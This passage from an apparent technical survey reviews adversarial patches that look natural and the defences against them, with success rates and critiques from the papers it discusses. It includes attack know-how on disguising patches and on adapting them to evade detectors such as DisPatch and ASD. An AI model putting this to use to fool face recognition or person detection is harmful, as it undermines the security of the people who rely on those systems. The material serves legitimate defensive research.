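Support for IAP's claim to stealth comes from a human study as well as image scores. Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people, all with a background in machine learning, 20 pairs of pictures. Each pair contained a clean picture and its patched version, made with IAP in half of the pairs and MPGD in the other half. Participants could answer that the left picture, the right picture, both or neither looked adversarial. They picked out the patched picture in 94.5% of the MPGD pairs but only 4.2% of the IAP pairs, or about 12 of 280 answers.

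This is strong evidence, because participants knew what to look for and could compare the patched image with the original, which a bystander can't do. But the "both clean" option probably hid some weak suspicions. After ten pairs with visible noise, a participant might dismiss a slight difference that they would have reported if forced to choose left or right. The study didn't include GDPA, so it doesn't show whether people notice IAP's patches more or less often than a generator's.

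It is still unknown whether such a faint patch works outside digital images. Dutta and Zhang report that printed patches succeeded 70% of the time "without specific adaptation", but their appendix describes several adaptations. They started from a picture of a sticker, as PS-GAN does, trained the patch at four positions, and counted any wrong answer as a success. They tested five kinds of object with five photographs each. The result shows that the optimiser can make an adversarial sticker, but such a sticker is visible, whereas the patches that people overlooked were only digital.

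IAP is easier to extend to black-box attacks. In one version, the attacker uses a surrogate model to choose the patch's position and produce a first draft, then refines the patch with up to 12,000 queries to the victim model. This untargeted attack succeeded in 89% to 97% of attempts on five classifiers. The LPIPS scores were 0.22 to 0.27, roughly twice as high as in the white-box attack on ResNet-50, so the patches matched the background less closely.

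### Staying close to a real picture

An attacker can make an adversarial sticker by starting from a photograph of a real one. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* introduces VRAP, which keeps every pixel of the patch within a limit ε of a real picture. With ε = 16, a pixel of brightness 120 can take any value from 104 to 136. The limit is measured from the sticker picture rather than the scene, so the patch still completely replaces the background it covers. VRAP is therefore designed to make the patch look realistic, whereas IAP is designed to make it consistent with its context.

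The method looks for

max over patches within ε ( min over positions and printing distortions ( J ) )

J is high when the victim model's output is far from the correct label. At each step, VRAP shifts the patch by up to ten pixels to find the position where the attack is weakest, then improves the patch there. Expectation over transformation would instead improve the attack's average strength across positions. To prepare the patch for printing, a similar search finds the change in brightness and contrast that weakens the attack most. The published objective adds total variation to a quantity that training maximises, which would reward rough patches. Since the patches are meant to be smooth, a minus sign is probably missing.

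With ε = 16 and a patch size of 0.3, which seems to mean 30% of the picture's width, VRAP succeeded more than 90% of the time on four ImageNet classifiers. An attack counts as a success only if the model still classifies the picture correctly with the unaltered sticker in place, a control many other papers lack. On 100 pictures, the same patches worked at nearly all positions on VGG16 and at about 80% of positions on the other models.

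The printed test covered a water bottle, a roll of toilet paper and a computer mouse. The classifier recognised each object beside the original sticker but not beside the adversarial one. Three examples can't establish a success rate, and the researchers relied on their own inspection to claim that the two stickers look the same.

### Borrowing a texture

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, give an attack the look of rust, stains or tree bark. Their method, AdvCam, uses style transfer, which redraws one picture in the colours and textures of another. The attacker chooses the region and the style picture by hand, and the method lowers

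L = L_style + L_content + L_smooth + λ * L_adv

L_style compares the two pictures through the feature maps of a trained network. For each pair of maps, it multiplies their values at every position and adds up the products. If one map has the values 1, 0 and 2 at three positions and another has 3, 1 and 0, the sum is 1 * 3 + 0 * 1 + 2 * 0 = 3. Rearranging the positions in both maps in the same way doesn't change the sum, so the measure captures which patterns occur together, such as brown patches with rough edges, but not where they are. L_content keeps the object recognisable, and the method raises λ until the attack succeeds.

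AdvCam made a VGG-19 classifier give a chosen label to 122 of 150 pictures, or 81%. The team made the patches on a separately trained network with the same architecture. In an online survey, 130 people judged whether individual pictures looked natural and realistic. They said yes to 80.7% of AdvCam's pictures, 77.3% of those with noise limited to 16 levels, and 19.0% of those with Brown and colleagues' patch. The difference between the first two rates is small enough to be due to chance. The published scores don't cover unaltered photographs, so it's unclear how close 80.7% is to the rate for real ones.

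The 77.3% for faint noise seems to conflict with Dutta and Zhang's study, where people picked out noise with the same limit 94.5% of the time. However, both the pictures and the task differed. People may well accept a slightly grainy photograph when they see it alone, but the noise is easy to spot when the clean original is beside it.

AdvCam worked better than faint noise when printed. In a test with printed tree bark, the noise attack worked only after Duan and colleagues raised its limit to 128 levels, which made it conspicuous. On a jersey, it failed even at that limit. AdvCam worked in both scenes. The team shows successful examples from 20 photographs per scene but gives no success rates.

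### Moving a genuine sticker

The most direct way to make a patch realistic is to use a real sticker. *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) keeps the sticker's pattern fixed and searches only for its position on the face and its angle. The sticker must not cover the eyes or mouth. The attack is black-box and relies on the scores the victim model returns.

The search begins with 120 random placements. In each round, it makes new ones by combining old ones and by testing the neighbours of the best, then keeps the ones that work better. Testing neighbours helps because successful positions cluster. In a preliminary test on two face datasets, they clustered on 96.5% and 97.8% of the faces that the sticker could disguise at all.

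With one of the three stickers, dodging succeeded on 64% to 76% of faces in the first dataset, after about 480 to 630 queries. Trying every position at 30 angles raised the success rate by only three or four percentage points and took more than 11,000 queries. The search therefore comes close to the best success rate this sticker allows. For a fifth to a third of the faces, depending on the model, no placement worked.

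Impersonation succeeded 30% to 51% of the time across all three stickers and both datasets. The targets were easy, because each was the person the model already ranked second for that face. Dodging succeeded 39% to 46% of the time on a commercial service.

The main advantage of the sticker is that printing can't spoil its pattern. When nine volunteers wore stickers and turned their heads, the attack succeeded in 82% to 98% of video frames. The volunteers were selected, so these figures don't show that the attack works better on real faces than on photographs. The sticker looks realistic, but a cartoon between someone's eyebrows would still attract a guard's attention, and Wei and colleagues did not test whether people notice it.

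### What a generator buys, and what it costs

Each direct method needs an existing image to copy, whether a background, a photograph or a sticker. A trained generator can produce new designs, while a run of IAP produces one patch for one picture. An attacker could give VRAP a photograph of real eyeglass frames, but impersonation may fail if pixel changes are tightly limited, as it did in Sharif and colleagues' test with such a limit.

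Generators are also faster once trained. IAP takes about 19 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card, mostly to choose the patch's position. At that rate, it would need two and a half hours for the 470 faces that GDPA handled in seconds, though the difference hardly matters to someone preparing one road sign.

An attacker who uses a generative model must either collect thousands of pictures to train it or accept whatever a pretrained model can draw. Duan and colleagues also argued in 2020 that GANs are hard to steer towards a chosen wrong label, but GDPA's targeted results have since weakened that objection.

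Disguising a patch can also weaken it. An undisguised patch was stronger throughout the GAN comparison, and T-SEA transferred better than DiffPatch. Papers on generative patches tend to play this down. Hu and colleagues call their GAN patches competitive, and *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2025), the published version of DiffPatch, claims strength comparable to the best undisguised patches.

Few experiments compare a generator with direct optimisation at the same patch size and with the same access to the victim model:

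| Generator and direct rival | Shared conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial generative nets, 2016 eyeglasses | White-box, same outline | Similar digital success; people found the generated frames more realistic |
| GDPA, ROA | White-box, same area | GDPA ahead in 11 of 12 tests, mostly by small margins |
| GenAP, free pixels | Same eyeglass area, ArcFace as surrogate | GenAP transferred better to other face models |
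| BigGAN search, free pixels | About 7% of an ImageNet picture, same surrogate | 11% success on the surrogate, against 90% |
| GDPA, IAP | White-box, 14% of the picture | IAP ahead in 7 of 8 tests and much closer to the background |

Other comparisons test the attacks under different conditions. Wei and colleagues report that their sticker fooled three face-recognition models 64% to 76% of the time, compared with 10% to 21% for adversarial glasses. But the sticker attack queried each target model hundreds of times, while the glasses were designed using another model and tested on the targets without any queries.

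Bai and colleagues' generator and IAP both redraw the background, but the generator's patches covered less than 2% of the picture and only had to cause some wrong answer, while IAP's patches had to produce a chosen label and needed far more area to do it well. The most useful comparison, which is still missing, would run both methods on the same pictures, with the same patch size and goal, to test whether a generator helps to hide a patch in its surroundings.

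## Do defences catch patches that look natural?

A patch that people overlook may still be easy for software to find. How much a disguise helps the attacker depends on what the defence relies on:

- Detect-and-remove defences search for a region with strange texture or an unusually strong influence on the model's answer, then blank it out or repaint it. A disguise helps if it makes the region less unusual.
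- Regeneration defences redraw the picture with a generative model and keep the new version where it differs most from the original. A disguise helps if the model would redraw the patch much as it is.
- Adversarial training adds attacks to the victim model's training data. The model may then resist only similar attacks, whatever they look like to people.
- Certified defences come with a proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the answer. The patch's appearance plays no part in the proof.

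### A detector for adversarial eyeglasses

In an early test with adversarial generative nets (AGNs), Sharif and colleagues attached a detector to the face-recognition model VGG-Face. The detector is a small network that uses the model's internal features to classify each picture as adversarial or not. They trained it on 20 photographs of each of 170 people and an adversarial version of each photograph. On 20 other people, it caught every attack and raised no false alarms (100% recall and 100% precision).

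The team then added the detector to the loss used to train the glasses, so that the generator also learned to make frames the detector would classify as "not adversarial". Dodging still succeeded in every attempt. Impersonation succeeded in 100% of attempts on the 10-person model and 90% on the 143-person model, about the same as without the detector. The main drawback for the attacker was that the frames looked less realistic, and survey participants took them for real designs less often.

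The detector's perfect score therefore applied only to attacks that didn't try to avoid it. An attack is adaptive if the attacker knows the defence and designs the patch to get past it. Here, the attacker could inspect all of the detector's parameters. Sharif and colleagues don't report how often the detector caught glasses made without knowledge of it, so it's unclear how much protection a secret detector would give.

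### Patches that don't stand out

Later defences target patches specifically. Jedi detects regions with high entropy, where pixel values are unusually disordered, and SAC uses a network trained to outline patches. Others locate the region that most influences the model's output, following Brown and colleagues' argument that patches work by being salient.

Dutta and Zhang checked this assumption on IAP, their faint patch that imitates the background. In about 70% of the patched pictures, the point with the highest Grad-CAM attention lay outside the patch. They then tested five attacks against six defences, including Jedi and SAC, on ImageNet pictures. They made all the patches on an undefended ResNet-50 and didn't adapt them. An attack succeeded if the model still answered "toaster" after the defence had processed the picture. The averages are calculated from the published results:

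| Patch | No defence | Average over six defences | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 99.1% | 19.9% | 0% and 46.8% |
| LaVAN | 100% | 33.7% | 0.3% and 54.0% |
| GDPA, opacity 0.4 | 93.7% | 46.5% | 1.3% and 94.0% |
| MPGD, noise limited to 16 levels | 97.8% | 73.6% | 11.6% and 95.7% |
| IAP | 99.5% | 94.4% | 78.6% and 100% |

IAP evaded each defence most of the time, without being adapted to any of them. But these defences were mostly built for salient patches, so they are least suited to a patch that hardly changes the picture.

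MPGD's patches succeeded far more often than the conspicuous patches, but not because they look natural. They are plain noise, and people easily spotted them beside the clean picture. They apparently succeeded because each pixel changes so little. GDPA's generated patches, at an opacity of 0.4, got past one defence 94% of the time and another only 1%. The test included no opaque patches that look like real objects, such as stickers or eyeglass frames, so we can't tell from it how these defences would handle them.

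The scoring also favours the defences. If a defence blots out the dog along with the patch and the model answers "blanket", the attack counts as a failure because the answer isn't "toaster".

### Redrawing the picture with a diffusion model

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, use a diffusion model to defend object detectors. Their method, DisPatch, has four steps:

1. Divide the picture into a chessboard of 32 by 32 squares. The diffusion model fills in all the white squares using the black ones as context, and separately fills in the black squares using the white ones. The two results together make a complete new copy.
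2. Measure how far each pixel's colour has moved, and smooth the result.
3. Sort the pixels into two groups, those that changed a little and those that changed a lot.
4. Replace the second group with the redrawn pixels and keep the original everywhere else.

For example, if a pixel's red, green and blue values change from (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), the distance in step 2 is √(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.49. Step 3 has no fixed threshold, so DisPatch also redraws part of a picture that has no patch, but this did little harm in the tests.

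The method relies on a model trained on ordinary photographs to redraw ordinary regions faithfully but not reproduce an adversarial pattern. Disguised patches test this assumption well because a picture of a dog is closer to an ordinary photograph than a garish pattern is.

Ma and colleagues retrained Hu and colleagues' GAN patches and an older undisguised patch against three detectors: YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR. They put a patch on every person in 288 pictures and compared several defences. In this test, the attacker knew the detector but not the defence. The table shows mAP averaged over the three detectors, calculated from the published results, so a higher number means a better defence:

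| Defence | No patch | Undisguised patch | GAN patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 55.5% | 76.6% |
| SAC | 92.4% | 62.0% | 76.1% |
| NutNet | 94.3% | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| Jedi | 94.2% | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| PAD | 93.9% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| DisPatch | 95.1% | 92.2% | 89.0% |

Without a defence, the undisguised patch does much more damage than the GAN patch, but with any of the last four defences in place, the GAN patch does at least as much damage. SAC doesn't help against GAN patches at all.

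DisPatch outperforms the other defences on both kinds of patch but, like them, is less effective against the GAN patch. On YOLOv3, it recovers 98% of the performance lost to the undisguised patch and 66% of that lost to the GAN patch.

DisPatch takes about 0.3 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card, so it suits recorded video better than use in a moving car. PAD, the closest competing defence, takes more than a minute. Ma and colleagues also tested DisPatch on videos of a person wearing a printed patch. It greatly reduced the attack's success, but the patch was not disguised.

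### What happens when the attacker knows about DisPatch?

Ma and colleagues also trained adaptive patches against YOLOv3, using the loss

L = L_attack + α * (average distance between the patch and its redrawn version)

The second term rewards patches that the diffusion model leaves alone. A larger α puts more weight on avoiding the defence:

| GAN patch | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
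| mAP without DisPatch | 70.7% | 76.5% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| mAP with DisPatch | 84.0% | 84.5% | 86.4% | 86.8% |

As α rose, DisPatch flagged less of the patch, but the patch also became weaker, so the attacker gained nothing overall. The same happened with the undisguised patch. Ma and colleagues found that the gradients of the two terms pointed in largely opposite directions during almost all of that patch's training.

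This is encouraging, but the attack was fairly limited. The added term makes the whole patch resist redrawing, which is more than an attacker needs. A more direct attack would run each trial patch through DisPatch, pass the result to the detector, and use the detector's final output to improve the patch. The grouping in step 3 makes the gradient harder to compute, but an attacker could approximate it. Lin and colleagues already trace gradients through several denoising steps to make their patches.

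The tests also didn't include patches made by diffusion models. If a patch comes from a model much like the one in the defence, the defence may well redraw it with few changes.

### Strong contrast as a warning sign

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a defence called ASD in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. It uses a wavelet transform to find regions with strong contrast. The transform measures how much brightness changes between neighbouring areas at several scales.

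In a block of two by two pixels, the transform subtracts the left column's brightness from the right column's. ASD averages such values over a small neighbourhood and flags the area if the result exceeds 0.17, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Fine stripes alternating between 0.4 and 0.6 exceed this threshold, but stripes between 0.45 and 0.55 don't. ASD repeats the check on larger blocks to find coarser patterns, then blurs the flagged areas.

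An attacker can get past this check by keeping the patch's contrast low. Zhang and colleagues limited the patch's brightness range to 0.17, which gave it less contrast than typical parts of a photograph. Even with ASD in use, this patch lowered the average precision of an ordinary Faster R-CNN to 58.8%. (Average precision is the same as mAP when people are the only class.) They therefore combine ASD with a detector that has had adversarial training against small pixel changes. With this combination, average precision was still 88.0% under the strongest of three adaptive attacks.

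They argue that each part makes up for the other's weaknesses, because a pattern with low contrast must be a small change to the picture. But their proof shows only that small pixel changes produce low contrast, which doesn't mean that low contrast implies small changes. For example, a patch that turns dark cloth a uniform pale grey greatly changes every pixel it covers but has contrast only at its edge. The experiments therefore support combining the two parts better than the proof does.

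The closest thing to a disguised patch in these experiments is AdvCaT, clothing with an adversarial camouflage pattern in four colours. The table also includes NAPGuard, a 2024 detector made for naturalistic patches. All the attackers knew the defence, and every row uses the same adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, which scores about 96% on pictures without an attack:

| Attack | No added defence | NAPGuard | ASD |
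|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised patch | 55.5% | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Undisguised patch on a T-shirt | 9.6% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| Undisguised pattern all over the clothes | 29.1% | 27.6% | 70.1% |
| Camouflage pattern all over the clothes | 39.6% | 41.3% | 54.6% |

ASD helps least against the camouflage, adding 15 percentage points compared with 33 to 52 for the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues note that the four camouflage colours limit the pattern's contrast, which ASD detects. A natural look therefore helps the attacker in this case.

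NAPGuard adds about 27 points against each of the first two attacks but less than two against the camouflage. The camouflage isn't a good test of NAPGuard's main purpose, because a pattern covering all of someone's clothes has no clear outline, unlike a picture of a dog on a shirt. Zhang and colleagues didn't test GAN or diffusion patches, but they point out that NAPGuard's original evaluation lacked adaptive attacks.

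### Recognising patches of a new kind

A detector trained on example patches may fail on patches unlike them. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured this with ten ready-made patches on ImageNet and COCO pictures. They extracted features from each picture with a pretrained network and trained simple classifiers to tell patched pictures from clean ones.

When the training and test pictures contained the same patch, the best detector was right about 99% of the time. When it was trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 80% on COCO and 77% on ImageNet. Guessing would give about 50% if the test used equal numbers of clean and patched pictures. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the high scores on familiar patches give "a false sense of security".

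Training on a single patch makes the task unusually hard, and training on a more varied set would probably help. But all ten patches were undisguised and none was adaptive. If accuracy falls by about 20 points from one undisguised patch to another, we can't expect a detector trained on such patches to recognise one generated to look like a dog or a pair of glasses.

Detectors using features from VGG16 worked best on familiar patches, but those using a vision transformer's features worked better on new ones.

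### Training a classifier on generated patches

Adversarial training needs a constant supply of new attacks. GDPA's fast generator can provide them. Li and Ji train the generator and the classifier in turn. The generator learns to raise the classifier's loss on patched pictures, and the classifier learns to lower it:

min over classifiers ( max over generators ( average loss on patched pictures ) )

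As the classifier improves, the generator has to find new weak spots. Li and Ji then tested the hardened classifiers with three other attacks. The table gives accuracy under the strongest version of each:

| Pictures and attack | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: attacked | GDPA training: clean | GDPA training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2016 eyeglasses | 98.9% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
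| Traffic signs, stickers | 98.7% | 24.3% | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet, LaVAN over 5% of the picture | 76.6% | 0.1% | 62.2% | 53.2% |

The gain on faces and traffic signs is large, and clean accuracy barely drops. On ImageNet, the classifier trained on GDPA attacks loses 14 points of accuracy on clean pictures, so it would make many more mistakes in ordinary use. Training on attacks from ROA, which searches for the best place for each patch, also lowered clean accuracy, to 62.0%, and gave 50.6% accuracy under attack.

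All three test attacks are undisguised, and the eyeglasses are the 2016 frames, not those from AGNs. This matters less here than for a detector that looks for odd textures. An attacker who can choose any colours for the frames could also choose realistic ones, so a realistic design should do no better than the best unrestricted design of the same shape. The argument depends on the unrestricted search finding a design close to the best one, and GenAP's success in transfer shows that it may not.

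These experiments differ in whether they included generated patches and whether the attacker knew the defence:

| Defence | Generated patches in the test? | Did the attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of Sharif and colleagues | Yes, AGN glasses | Yes |
| Six defences tested by Dutta and Zhang | Yes, GDPA | No |
| GDPA training | No | Apparently, as the attacks ran on the hardened model |
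| DisPatch | Yes, GAN patches | Yes, in a separate test |
| ASD, and NAPGuard in the same test | No, but camouflage | Yes |
| Detectors of Kumar and Agarwal | No | No |

Only the 2019 detector and DisPatch were tested against generated patches from an attacker who knew the defence. The detector failed, while DisPatch withstood the one adaptive method that Ma and colleagues tried.

### How PatchCleanser's guarantee works

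PatchCleanser, a 2022 certified defence for image classifiers, covers different parts of the picture and checks whether the classifier's answers agree, without trying to recognise patches.

The defender first decides on the largest patch to guard against, then arranges a set of masks so that at least one of them completely covers such a patch wherever it lies. For example, if a picture is 10 columns wide and the patch is at most 2 columns wide, three masks over columns 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10 are enough. A real picture needs a similar arrangement from top to bottom as well. PatchCleanser then proceeds as follows:

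1. Apply each mask on its own and record the classifier's answer. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they don't, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, keep it in place, and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all of these answers match the first mask's answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, return the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to any picture that the classifier gets right, before the attack, under every possible pair of masks. Suppose the right answer is "dog". The attacker adds a patch, and mask M covers it completely. With M in place, the patched picture is identical to the clean picture with M in place, so the classifier answers "dog". There are then three possibilities:

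- All the answers in step 1 agree. Since M gives "dog", they must all be "dog".
- "Dog" is the majority answer. Every minority answer is then wrong and fails step 2, because one of the second masks is M, which hides the patch and brings back "dog". Step 3 returns "dog".
- "Dog" is a minority answer. M passes step 2, because the patch stays hidden and every second mask also gives "dog". No wrong answer can pass, for the same reason as before.

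The argument does not depend on the patch's colours or texture, so it holds for random noise, a perfect doodle or a soft-mask blend, as long as every changed pixel lies under the mask M. It also holds against an attacker who knows exactly how PatchCleanser works.

### What the guarantee costs

The masks have to be larger than the patch. For a picture 224 pixels wide with six mask positions in each direction, the mask width for a patch of width p is

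mask width = p + ⌈(224 − p + 1) / 6⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. A patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of the picture and needs masks 64 pixels wide, which cover 8%. IAP's patches are 84 pixels wide and need masks 107 pixels wide, which cover 23%. Two of those can hide almost half of the picture, and the guarantee then applies only if the classifier still gets the right answer in every case.

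A disguise can therefore matter indirectly, because a faint patch usually has to be larger to work, and a defender can certify fewer pictures against larger patches. A guarantee designed for patches covering 2% of the picture does not apply to IAP's larger patches.

Checking whether the guarantee covers a picture also requires knowing the picture's correct label. Researchers can count how many labelled test pictures are covered, but someone using the system on a new picture can't be sure the guarantee applies.

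Patches that are spread out can break the size assumption, because no single mask may cover them completely.

ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for object detectors, assumes that each picture contains only one patch. Ma and colleagues tested it on a set of pictures, most of which contained several patches. With GAN patches on Faster R-CNN, ObjectSeeker lowered mAP from 71.3% to 27.4%. It also lowered mAP on clean pictures, from 96.3% to 88.6%.
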